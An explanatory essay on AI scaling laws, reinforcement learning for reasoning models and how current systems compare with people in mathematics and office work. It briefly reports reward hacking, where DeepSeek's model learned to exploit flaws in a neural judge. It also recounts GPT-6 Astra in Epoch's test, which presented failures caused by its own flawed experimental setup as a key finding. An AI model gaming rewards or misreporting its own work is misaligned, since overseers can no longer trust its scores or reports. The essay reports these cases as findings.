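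In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens. They also found that the loss falls smoothly, but they disagreed with Kaplan and colleagues about how to use more compute. For ten times the compute, Kaplan and colleagues had recommended a model about 5.5 times as large and only 1.8 times as much text, while Hoffmann and colleagues recommended making both a little over three times as large.

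"Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models" compared two DeepMind models, Gopher and Chinchilla, that used about the same amount of training compute. Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla was a quarter of the size and was trained on more than four times as much text. It scored 67.5% on a broad test of school and professional knowledge, compared with 60% for Gopher.

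Hoffmann and colleagues attributed the disagreement to the learning rate, which sets the size of each correction and which developers lower gradually during a run. Kaplan and colleagues had used the same learning-rate schedule for all their runs and measured losses partway through, when the corrections were still large. A run scheduled to end at that point would have reached a lower loss.

Tomer Porian and colleagues reproduced both results in 2024 and traced the difference to three technical causes. Kaplan and colleagues had left the network's last layer out of their count of operations, and that layer accounts for a large part of the total in a small model. Their smallest runs also spent too long warming up, and they had not tuned the training settings separately for each model size. When Porian and colleagues corrected these problems, the recommendation matched Chinchilla's, and the learning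 rate schedule mattered little. A curve can therefore fit its data over many powers of ten and still lead to bad decisions about how to build the next model, which supports Thompson and colleagues' distrust of curves from small networks.

### The price of a lower loss

The formula that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted has three terms:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, and N and D are the numbers of parameters and training tokens, as before. E is the loss that would remain with an unlimited network and unlimited data, because text is partly unpredictable. For example, nobody can know which name will follow "My sister is called". The second term is the loss added by having a limited network, and the third is the loss added by having limited data. A and B set the size of these two terms, and α and β set how fast they shrink as N and D grow. The fit gave E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α =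 0.34 and β = 0.28.

The formula gives 1.69 + 0.084 + 0.163 = 1.937 for Chinchilla and 1.69 + 0.052 + 0.251 = 1.993 for Gopher. Compared with Chinchilla, Gopher's larger size lowers its total by 0.032, but its smaller amount of training text raises it by 0.088.

Only the last two terms can fall, and together they make up the reducible loss. Since C ≈ 6 × N × D, a developer with a fixed budget has to trade parameters against tokens. With these exponents, the best way to spend ten times the compute is to make the model 2.8 times as large and train it on 3.5 times as much text. Both terms then shrink at the same rate, and the reducible loss is proportional to

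C^(−αβ/(α + β)) = C^(−0.154)

Ten times the compute multiplies the reducible loss by 10^(−0.154), or 0.70, so it falls by about 30%. Halving it takes 2^(1/0.154), or about 90 times as much compute. Starting from Chinchilla, the formula predicts the following:

| Training compute | Reducible loss | Total loss |
|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla's | 0.247 | 1.937 |
| 10 times as much | 0.173 | 1.863 |
| 100 times as much | 0.122 | 1.812 |
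| 1,000 times as much | 0.085 | 1.775 |

The first step lowers the loss by 0.074, which raises the typical probability of the right token from 14.4% to 15.5%. The third step lowers the loss by half as much and takes a hundred times as much computation. Under the formula, more computation always improves prediction, but each further step takes more computation and brings a smaller improvement.

In Thompson and colleagues' terms, compute rises with about the 6.5th power of performance. This is above their theoretical minimum of the fourth power, which the formula gives if both exponents are 0.5, but well below the 12th power they measured on ImageNet. The comparison with ImageNet somewhat favors language models, because the ImageNet figure covers all errors, while the language-model figure excludes the error that no network can remove.

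The figure of 90 is also uncertain. In 2024, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues at Epoch AI reconstructed the Chinchilla data from a published graph and got exponents of about 0.35 and 0.37. With those exponents, halving the reducible loss takes about 50 times as much compute.

Developers no longer follow Chinchilla's split between parameters and data. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) describes training a model with 35 billion active parameters on 30 trillion tokens, which is more than 850 tokens per active parameter, compared with Chinchilla's 20. This wastes some training compute, but the smaller model takes less compute to run.

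The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that prediction has kept improving with more training computation over six orders of magnitude in model size. It cautions that scaling laws are inferred from past training runs and may break down when runs use more computation.

### The flat years

Outsiders had little way to check the regularity on the largest models until November 2026, when Pachocki published a series of losses for OpenAI's models. The losses were measured on a fixed snapshot of company code that OpenAI keeps out of training, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. Microsoft then tested its own model on the same code. The last column below converts each loss into the typical probability (the geometric mean) that the model gives to the right token.

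| Model | Loss on OpenAI's code | Typical probability |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% |
| Microsoft's MAI-Base-2 | 0.819 | 44% |
| OpenAI model that began to solve open mathematical problems | about 0.76 | 47% |

Pachocki expects more new abilities at a loss of 0.68 to 0.7, where the model would typically give the correct next token a probability of about 50%. These figures can't be compared with Chinchilla's 1.94, because that loss is for general text split into different tokens, and code is more repetitive than prose and easier to predict.

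The loss stayed nearly flat for years, from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, then began to fall again with GPT-5.3. According to Mowshowitz, GPT-6.2 is far ahead of GPT-5.2, and OpenAI's next internal model is further ahead still.

In late 2024, Bloomberg and The Information reported that recent large training runs had disappointed OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, as Understanding AI's *It's the end of pretraining as we know it* recounts. News outlets ran headlines declaring that scaling was dead. OpenAI's next big model, Orion, was better than its predecessors, but it improved on them by much less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Anthropic had promised Claude 3.5 Opus by the end of the year, then removed the date from its website.

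The research firm SemiAnalysis disputed this. It reported that Claude 3.5 Opus had improved as much as expected for its size, and that Anthropic had kept it in-house to generate training data for the smaller Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Understanding AI replied that both accounts could be true. Anthropic already charged five times as much for its older Opus model as for Sonnet, so it could have sold a dramatically better Opus at a high price, but it didn't. It is fair to infer that the new Opus was not dramatically better as a product, but this doesn't tell us whether the loss had stopped falling.

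OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and later discontinued it. Yet its technical improvement was consistent with scaling laws, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and OpenAI's series also supports this. Mowshowitz notes that GPT-4.5 scored about as well as the much later GPT-5.5. More training computation had therefore improved prediction, as expected from the formula, but the model was not worth the cost of running when smaller ones trained to reason were improving so quickly.

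The rest of the flat stretch most likely occurred because OpenAI stopped making each pretraining run larger than the last. GPT-5 used less pretraining compute than GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI estimates reported by Transformer. Josh You estimated that OpenAI had about 500,000 chips at the start of 2025, and that continuing the old pattern would have tied up about half of them for three months. OpenAI also needed those chips to serve users and run experiments, and reasoning offered comparable gains at a small fraction of the cost.

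A loss that stays level while compute stays level is not evidence against scaling. It is still a little surprising, because training methods were improving in those years and should have lowered the loss even at the same compute. Perhaps OpenAI used these improvements to make its models cheaper instead of better at prediction. The way it measured the loss may also have hidden some progress.

### How far to trust the series

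A model's average loss per token depends on how long the tokens are. Suppose a tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, splits a file into 1,000 tokens, and a model predicts them with an average loss of 0.91, for a total of 910. If a second tokenizer splits the same file into 950 longer tokens, a model that predicts the file equally well has the same total loss but a higher average, 0.96, because the total is divided by fewer tokens.

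OpenAI made a change of this kind between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, when it moved to a tokenizer with a vocabulary about twice as large. Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the series may not correct for this. If it doesn't, and the new tokens are on average longer for this code, GPT-4 looks better than it should compared with later models, and some of the plateau is an artifact of the tokenizer change. The steep fall in 2026 would not be affected, since the models on both sides of it came after the change.

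The choice of text could distort the series in the other direction. Pachocki warns that predicting code is a poor measure of GPT-2 and GPT-3 because of what they were trained on, and the same problem may affect later models to a lesser degree. A model trained on more code will predict code better, but not necessarily anything else, and an older model's training data can't include programming libraries written after its training ended. Both effects favour newer models and could exaggerate the fall in 2026. They can't explain the plateau, because newer models had the same advantages then.

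Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes about AI scaling, worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but considers it possible, because OpenAI acknowledges that the held-out sample is small. A small sample probably distorts the exact loss values more than the ranking of the models, because all the models are tested on the same files and an unusually difficult file raises the loss for all of them.

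The best outside check comes from Microsoft, which tested its model on OpenAI's test text with permission. The model uses the same tokenizer as OpenAI's, so the two companies' figures are directly comparable. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, said its loss of 0.819 was in the same range as that of the base model of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A second company with its own training data can therefore get well below GPT-4's loss, so the improvement can't come only from OpenAI's models learning OpenAI's coding habits. But a single result can't confirm the shape of a curve, and it doesn't show whether prediction improves on text other than code, for which neither company has published a comparable series.

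The unknown floor is a more serious obstacle to interpreting the curve. Pachocki writes that OpenAI does not know how much of its code is inherently unpredictable, so it is unclear what share of the reducible loss the fall from 0.91 to 0.76 removed. If the floor were zero, the fall would have removed 16%, which by the Chinchilla exponent would require about three times the compute. With a floor of 0.5, it would have removed 37%, requiring about 19 times the compute, and with a floor of 0.65, it would have removed 58%, requiring about 270 times. These figures are illustrative, since the exponent comes from general text. But without knowing the floor, we can't say whether returns in 2026 were better or worse than the old scaling laws predicted.

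### Separating computing from better methods

Even if the floor were known, OpenAI's series could not show the effect of compute alone on the loss, because it tracks the loss over time, and both compute and methods changed from one model to the next. Pachocki credits both for the acceleration in 2026 but does not say how much each contributed. He adds that AI has contributed meaningfully to the design of the most recent models.

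Microsoft's model shows how much the methods can matter. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, with 80 billion active for each token, and Microsoft trained it on 16,000 chips for 38 days, according to Exame's *Microsoft usa 16 mil chips da Nvidia para treinar sua nova aposta* (2026). Mint's *Microsoft AI CEO claims its model beats OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 using less compute* reports that Suleyman told employees in October that the model was stronger than the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol and had taken a quarter of the compute. A month later he claimed only that the two were in the same range. Even so, matching the loss with a quarter of the compute would be a larger difference than many people would expect between two leading companies in the same year.

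To measure the effect of computing, a developer has to keep everything else the same. Microsoft AI does this with what it calls a scaling ladder. It trains a series of models with the same design, from 12 layers upwards, and gives each the same number of tokens per active parameter. It then fits a shorter version of the Chinchilla formula:

L = A × C^(−α) + E

To test a new method, engineers use it to train a second series of models of increasing size, then calculate how much compute the old method would have needed to reach the same loss. If the old method would have needed 1.3 times as much, the new one is worth a 30% increase in compute. They repeat the calculation at several sizes because the benefit of a new design or dataset often shrinks as training compute increases.

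*>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026), from Magic, a small company that builds coding models, reports four runs of one training recipe, ranging from about 10^21 to 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP. It gives the loss in bits per byte, which divides the total error by the size of the file instead of the number of tokens, so that models with different tokenizers can be compared. As training computation increased, the loss on private code fell from 0.246 to 0.222, then to 0.202 and 0.194. It also fell at every step on recent research papers and on worked solutions to mathematical problems.

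More computing was therefore still improving prediction in September 2026, with the method held constant, but the last step helped less than expected. It was a tenfold increase and lowered the loss on code by 0.008, while the step before was a 14-fold increase and lowered it by 0.020. Per tenfold increase, the last step brought a little under half as much improvement as the one before. The Chinchilla exponents predict about 70% as much, whatever the value of the floor. The other two tests show a similar drop. Magic's largest run may have had poorer settings or less fresh text than the others, or returns may be falling faster at that scale. Four runs are too few to tell, and Magic's largest is still less than a twentieth the size of Llama 3's.

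According to Magic's figures, its third run used roughly 50 times less compute than DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading Chinese open model, to reach the same loss on private code. By the Chinchilla exponent, using 50 times more compute would nearly halve the reducible loss, so a company that only buys more chips and stops looking for better methods gives up a large gain.

A small fall in loss can accompany a large gain in ability. Magic briefly trained its two largest models on mathematics with reinforcement learning, then tested them on 400 private competition problems. The larger model solved 72% and the smaller one 31%, although their losses on worked solutions had differed by only 9%. The larger model had the advantage of more reinforcement learning, because Magic set the amount in proportion to each model's pretraining compute.

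The relation between training compute and test scores varies by subject. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, collected results for about 7,000 models and estimated the score that only the top 2% exceed at each level of pretraining compute. This score rises with compute along an S-shaped curve, so it eventually levels off. On four of the six tests, a curve fitted to one generation of open models also fit the next, with the share of models scoring at or below it within two percentage points of the intended 98%. On those tests, newer methods had not raised the top scores much for a given amount of compute. In difficult mathematics, top scores at the same level of pretraining compute kept rising with later models.

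## Teaching networks to reason step by step with reinforcement learning

From 2024, developers also used computing power for reinforcement learning, to teach pretrained models which steps to write before answering. As a result, top scores in difficult mathematics kept rising at the same level of pretraining compute.

### Grading attempts against one another

The Chinese company DeepSeek published the best-documented example. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes its method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which repeats four steps:

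1. The model receives a question with a checkable answer and writes several attempts. It picks each token at random according to its own probabilities, so the attempts differ.
2. A program scores every attempt. In mathematics it compares the final answer with the known one, and in programming it runs the code on test cases.
3. The program compares each score with the average for the group. The result is the attempt's advantage.
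4. The training procedure adjusts the parameters to make attempts with a positive advantage more probable and attempts with a negative advantage less probable.

The advantage of an attempt with score r is

(r − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group)

Suppose the model makes four attempts and only the first is right, so the scores are 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. The right attempt gets an advantage of 0.75/0.433, or 1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.58. If three attempts are right instead, each right one gets 0.58 and the wrong one gets −1.73. A rare success therefore changes the model more than a common one. If all four attempts are right, or all four are wrong, every score equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the question. Developers therefore need problems that the current model solves only some of the time.

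GRPO keeps the model from changing too fast in two ways. It stops rewarding an attempt once the attempt's probability has risen by more than a set ratio, and it subtracts a penalty that grows as the model diverges from a reference copy of itself. DeepSeek replaced the reference copy every 400 training steps.

GRPO gives every token in an attempt the same advantage. If the model writes a page of unproductive steps before reaching the right answer, GRPO reinforces those steps too. Training favors useful steps over useless ones only across many attempts, because useful steps appear more often in the successful ones.

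### What DeepSeek and OpenAI gained

DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning to its pretrained model DeepSeek-V3-Base without first showing it worked solutions. Each training step used 32 questions with 16 attempts at each, and the run lasted 10,400 steps, or about 5.3 million attempts. On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong school students, the model's success rate per attempt rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the model's most common answer to each problem raised the score to 86.7%.

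R1-Zero's chains of thought grew steadily longer during training, although nobody rewarded the model for writing more. It began to check its work and try other approaches, and at one point it suddenly used the word "wait" much more often. Its accuracy jumped when DeepSeek doubled the maximum length of an attempt to 65,536 tokens.

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes how DeepSeek fixed this in the finished model, R1. DeepSeek first trained the base model on a few thousand readable examples and then applied reinforcement learning. It next trained the model to imitate about 800,000 samples (the count given in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, 2024) and applied reinforcement learning again. R1 scored 79.8% on AIME, hardly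 more than R1-Zero, so the extra stages mostly made the model more pleasant to use.

OpenAI had done this first with o1, which it previewed in September 2024, though it published much less about the method. GPT-4o solved 12% of the same AIME problems and o1 solved 74%. The stronger o3 followed in April 2025. The gains extended to programming. The research group METR measures software tasks by how long they take a human programmer. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives METR's estimates that GPT-4 could complete 4-minute tasks, o1 40-minute tasks and GPT-5 3-hour tasks.

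### Equal loss, unequal ability

Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 study of scaling laws, is now Anthropic's chief science officer. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's loss curve in reply to OpenAI's. Kaplan compares losses with scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports the figures for OpenAI's models:

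| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5's larger pretraining run raised its score 10 points above GPT-4o's, but o3 gained 22 points with almost no change in loss. Similarly, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all had a loss of 0.279 on Anthropic's data but scored 130, 132.9 and 140.5, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

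Kaplan was arguing against Pachocki's proposal to pace AI development by pretraining loss, and so chose the models that show the weakness of that measure. That choice doesn't make the figures less reliable, but they don't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, because the reasoning models also write far more before they answer and OpenAI may have changed other parts of the training.

DeepSeek's V3 and R1 allow a cleaner comparison because they came from the same pretrained network and appeared less than a month apart. Epoch AI puts V3 at 133.1 on the public version of the index and R1 at 139.7. Before reasoning models, the best score rose by about 6 points a year, so the new training added roughly a year's progress.

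The best ECI score has since risen by 14 points a year, on a scale that fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) had already found an acceleration in three of four measures of ability, with a one-off jump when reasoning models appeared and a faster trend afterwards. Reinforcement learning can't account for the whole difference, though, because Epoch AI counts every model after GPT-4.5 as a reasoning model, and the ones from 2026 also had better pretraining. It is hard to work out how much pretraining contributed, because 机器之心 reports that METR found OpenAI's loss had been falling 4 to 10 times faster since early 2026 without a comparable acceleration in the ECI.

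### What more reinforcement learning buys

The early gains were cheap. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't* estimates that the new methods let developers reach the same performance with about a tenth of the pretraining compute. In its illustration, spending on pretraining falls from $200 million to $20 million, while spending on later training stays at $2 million.

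Gains from reinforcement learning can't stay this cheap for long. When the reinforcement learning costs $2 million, tripling it adds little to the total cost of training, but after four triplings it costs $162 million, almost as much as the large pretraining run it replaced. OpenAI used about ten times as much reinforcement learning compute to train o3 as o1, and o3 scored 6.5 points higher on Anthropic's index.

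Khatri, Madaan and colleagues at Meta and several universities studied the returns systematically in 2025, using more than 400,000 chip-hours. They found that the success rate follows an S-shaped curve:

success = start + (ceiling − start) / (1 + (M/C)^s)

Here C is the compute spent on reinforcement learning, M is the amount that brings half of the possible gain, and s sets how steep the curve is. With a start of 20%, a ceiling of 60% and s = 1, the model reaches 40% at M. Ten times as much compute takes it to 56%, and a hundred times as much to 59.6%. The fit was good enough to predict the second half of a 100,000-hour run from the first half.

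The ceiling depends on the model, the problems and the training recipe, so developers can raise it. A larger model had a higher ceiling and overtook a smaller one using a sixth of the smaller model's reinforcement learning compute. Allowing longer attempts at each problem slowed training at first but also raised the ceiling. Many other details that researchers argue about changed only how quickly the model approached the ceiling. Pretraining and reinforcement learning therefore work best together, and a developer who stops improving the pretrained model will eventually gain little from more reinforcement learning.

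### One bit per attempt

Reinforcement learning gets very little information from each attempt. In pretraining, every token comes with a right answer, whereas a score of right or wrong provides at most 1 bit for a whole attempt. It provides that much only if the model succeeds half the time, and with a success rate of 1%, the average falls to 0.08 bits. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* reports that tasks that take more than a million tokens and end in success or failure give less than 1 bit per million tokens, or about a millionth as much information per operation as pretraining.

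However, some information can be much more useful than the rest. Much of what a model learns in pretraining, such as which name follows "My sister is called", doesn't help with mathematics, while a score for a proof is directly relevant to the skill the developer wants. R1-Zero's success rate on AIME rose fivefold over 5.3 million attempts, which produced at most 5.3 million bits of right-or-wrong feedback, or less than 700 kilobytes.

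Producing the attempts also uses chips inefficiently. DeepSeek-V3 has 37 billion parameters active for each token, and its pretraining on 14.8 trillion tokens took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. If R1-Zero's attempts averaged 10,000 tokens, at 10 operations per parameter per token they took about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, or 0.6% of the pretraining total. Yet DeepSeek reported about 101,000 chip-hours for R1-Zero, nearly 4% of the chip-hours for pretraining. A model writes its attempts one token at a time, and the chips spend much of that time moving parameters from memory instead of calculating.

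### The price of a longer answer

Reasoning models also use more computation each time they answer. At 2 operations per parameter per token, R1 needs 3.7 × 10^13 FLOP to write a 500-token answer. With 20,000 tokens of reasoning, it needs 1.5 × 10^15 FLOP, forty times as much. About 2.2 billion of these longer answers would take as much computation as pretraining did, and a service that gave 100 million of them a day would reach that number in 22 days.

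Longer reasoning brings diminishing returns. On a set of hard mathematics problems, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score rose by roughly the same amount each time the number of tokens it used doubled. Claude 3.6 Sonnet, which probably came from the same pretrained network, gave short answers and scored only slightly below what this trend would predict for that number of tokens. Most of the newer model's advantage therefore came from using many more tokens, which it learned to do through reinforcement learning.

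A preview of OpenAI's o3 needed 172 times as much computing to roughly halve its error rate on the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. In December 2024, it scored 75.7% with 6 attempts and about 330,000 tokens per puzzle, and 87.5% with 1,024 attempts and about 57 million tokens per puzzle.

More reinforcement learning can partly substitute for longer answers. In OpenAI's charts for o1, the AIME score rises linearly with the logarithm of compute for both training and inference, but the slope for reinforcement learning is only about half as steep. Matching the gain from 100 times as much inference compute would therefore take about 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning compute. But developers pay for training once and for inference with every answer, so more training can still be cheaper for a model with many users.

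### Whether the reasoning is new

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning creates reasoning ability or draws out ability that models gained in pretraining. Pachocki takes the second view. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* reports that GPT-4 could already make good use of a chain of thought, and that this led OpenAI to build reasoning models. Guo and colleagues similarly conclude that pretrained models have "substantial potential" for complex reasoning, which hard questions and a reliable checker can unlock.

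In April 2025, Yang Yue and colleagues at Tsinghua University compared models trained with reinforcement learning to their pretrained originals. They counted a problem as solved if any of k attempts succeeded. The trained models solved more problems when k was 1, but the originals usually solved more when k was in the hundreds.

An example with two problems shows how this can happen. Suppose the original model solves the first problem in 10% of attempts and the second in 1%, and training raises the first rate to 90% but lowers the second to zero. With one attempt at each problem, the original model's average success rate is 5.5% and the trained model's is 45%. With 256 attempts at each, the original model almost certainly solves the first problem and has a 92% chance of solving the second, while the trained model can solve only the first. Yue and colleagues concluded that training made the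 models better at finding solutions they could already produce, but narrowed the range of problems they could solve.

DeepSeek's experiments with a smaller network also support this. A 32-billion-parameter model reached 47% on AIME after practising on its own attempts, and 72.6% after imitating solutions written by R1. Practice can reinforce only what a model sometimes does already, while imitating a stronger model can teach it new approaches.

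One reply is that a model given many attempts can reach the right answer by luck. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses have a 23% chance of including the right one. Wen and colleagues (2025) also required the reasoning to be correct, and by that standard the trained models did better than the originals at every number of attempts tested. Another reply is that the training was too short. Nvidia researchers trained a small model for more than 2,000 steps on a wide mixture of tasks, and it learned to solve some problems that the original model had failed on every attempt.

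*On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) partly reconciles these results. Its experiments use artificial reasoning problems built from known operations, so the researchers knew exactly what the pretraining data contained. Reinforcement learning enabled the model to solve problems that had been slightly too hard for it. It added little on problems that pretraining already covered, and it could not transfer a skill to a setting entirely absent from pretraining.

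The distinction hardly matters for long arguments. Suppose a pretrained model gets each step of a 1,000-step proof right half the time. Its chance of completing the proof is about 1 in 10^301, so repeated sampling would almost certainly never produce it. If training raises the reliability of each step to 99.9%, the chance becomes 37%. Pretraining may have taught the model each step, but the model could not write the whole proof before the further training. Yue and colleagues were probably right about the short training runs they examined. Their result is much weaker evidence about the models that solved open mathematical problems in 2026, since nobody could have found those solutions by repeatedly sampling a pretrained model.

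### Work without an answer key

Practice on checkable problems improved R1's intermediate versions more on such problems than on other work. In the first round of reinforcement learning, the AIME score rose from 59% to 74%. On AlpacaEval, where another language model judges answers to everyday requests, the score rose only from 50.1 to 55.8, and on Arena-Hard, a similar test, it fell from 77.0 to 73.2.

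Those scores rose sharply to 87.6 and 92.3 after the final stages. In the last round, DeepSeek added rewards from neural networks trained to judge which answers are helpful and safe. It used the preference-based rewards for only the last 400 of 1,700 steps, because longer training taught the model to exploit flaws in the judge, a problem called reward hacking. DeepSeek had avoided neural judges for mathematics and code for the same reason. Even programmed checkers can have loopholes. 机器之心 reports Kaplan's warning that a badly designed reward in any one of Anthropic's thousands of training environments can teach a model to raise its score without doing the task.

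Researchers have made some progress on work that is harder to check. In July 2025 an experimental OpenAI model wrote proofs in ordinary language for International Mathematical Olympiad problems, and former medallists graded them at gold-medal level. OpenAI said it had gone beyond training with clear-cut rewards to achieve this. But a proof is still easier to judge than most work.

The acceleration that Epoch AI found was also concentrated in mathematics and programming. Its fourth measure, based on unusual machine learning tasks, showed no acceleration, although the data went back only about a year before reasoning models. Models also had only five tries to submit working code and no outside tools, unlike the conditions developers train for. Few other tests could show whether progress sped up outside mathematics and programming, since most benchmarks use self-contained tasks with easily verified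 answers. Lee points out that in a workplace, the goal may change along the way, and people may not agree afterwards on whether the work was done well.

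## How the reasoning of current systems compares with people's

AI systems now compare best with people in mathematics, where answers are easiest to check. Much the same systems still fall short of a competent employee on ordinary office work.

### Mathematics in 2026

The International Mathematical Olympiad gives gifted school students nine hours to solve six problems. In July 2026, systems from two Chinese companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu, scored 100%, AFP reported in *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest*. According to NDTV, seven of the 666 human contestants also had perfect scores. People contributed the problems, and this helped the systems because each problem was known in advance to have a solution that a teenager could find in an afternoon. The statement in an open problem may be false or beyond any known method.

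On 26 October OpenAI released an AI-generated, computer-checked proof about Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force. It shows that the pure quantum version of the theory is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. That is half of a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. The other half, the "mass gap", was still open in late November. A committee of five outside experts accepted the proof in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026), but objected that the earlier human work it rests on had not been properly credited.

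The Riemann hypothesis states that every nontrivial zero of the zeta function has a real part of one-half. These zeros govern how the prime numbers are spread out. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a proof on 20 November after about six weeks of work with Claude.

According to IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Alpöge has said that he steered the project towards a promising approach and that Claude then made technical advances beyond his command of some of the mathematics. In one example from IBTimes UK's *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026), Claude suggested setting the length of a chain of theta lifts to the square root of X, a quantity in the argument. Theta lifts carry a highly symmetric function from one group of symmetries to another. Alpöge wrote that Claude "far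 outpaced" him near the end of the project.

The next day, members of the communities that maintain the Lean proof language and its main library, Mathlib, confirmed the result. All 175,187 files compiled, the theorem was the standard Riemann hypothesis, and the proof used no extra assumptions. Several independently written checkers also accepted the proof. The theorem is therefore proved, but the Oxford mathematician James Maynard noted that no human yet fully understands the proof.

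It is less clear how much of the thinking was new. In October an OpenAI model had proved the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis. Jonathan Keating, also of Oxford, told Hindustan Times in *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* that this earlier proof combined many ideas that people had toyed with but never put together. His first impression was that the full proof is quite different. But most human proofs also combine known ideas, so relying on them wouldn't make the reasoning less human.

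A person may also have solved the problem. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* reports that mathematicians are still working through a 900-page draft proof that Alessandro Maria Masullo wrote without AI and shared with colleagues months earlier. If the proof is correct, Claude and Alpöge matched the best human mathematics on this problem but did not surpass it.

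### Epoch AI's own office work

Three days before Alpöge's announcement, Epoch AI published a much less flattering result. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested those two models and four others on tasks from Epoch's own work, and none met the standard Epoch sets for its employees. Earlier that month, Fable 5.2 had set a record of 174 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

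In the October *Epoch Brief*, Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe that month's round of tests, in which Epoch gave slightly older models 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and the design of research projects. Each model got about as much background as a new employee would, along with a workspace and a Google account. It had one attempt at each task and no human help. Epoch graded the results against a list of the criteria it would use to judge an employee's work. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could safely hand the task over to the model.

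In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report that the two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. Models did better at clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than at work that called for judgment. When GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models, it set their token limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented those failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's graphic style to follow, but it put so much into one chart that readers would have struggled to get the point. An Epoch designer given the same task drew a clean, simple chart.

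A score of 65% can sound close to a pass. But suppose a task has ten points, and a model meets each one 65% of the time, independently of the others. It will meet all ten in

0.65^10 ≈ 1.3%

of attempts. To pass half the time, it would have to meet each point about 93% of the time. Real points are not independent, but the arithmetic shows how a model can do most things right and still hand in nothing that an employer would accept.

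The test is harsher than a real job in one way, because new employees can usually correct a bad draft. It also partly measures how well a model matches one small organisation's taste in charts, although mistaking a fault in one's own experiment for a discovery is an error regardless of taste. Models can sometimes meet the standard, and Hong and colleagues removed a basic charting task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try. Epoch now partly automates that step.

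AI systems show a similar shortfall on freelance work, but they are improving fast. In the Remote Labor Index, human judges compare an AI system's work on a freelance project with what a paid professional delivered. The best system at the index's release did at least as well as the professional on 2.5% of projects, and Fable 5 did so on 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Brand and Burnham (2026) argue in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that even a high score would not mean that AI could take over whole professions, because the projects are well defined and relatively self-contained.

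### Puzzles with unfamiliar rules

The ARC-AGI tests come closer to measuring reasoning separately from professional knowledge. ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 use the coloured-grid puzzles that HRM and TRM attempted, usually with two to six examples of each rule. ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, puts the solver in small interactive environments with no stated rules or goal.

Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* reproduces ARC Prize's verified results for two OpenAI models. The human figures below are from ARC Prize's 2025 launch of ARC-AGI-2. Costs are per puzzle on the first two tests and for the whole run on the third.

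| Solver | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 98.5%, $0.17 | 95.8%, $0.50 | 100%, $4,100 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.5%, $0.06 | 85.8%, $0.13 | 98.2%, $1,500 |
| Average person | 64%, $17 | 60%, $17 | – |
| Human panel | 98%, $17 | 100%, $17 | – |

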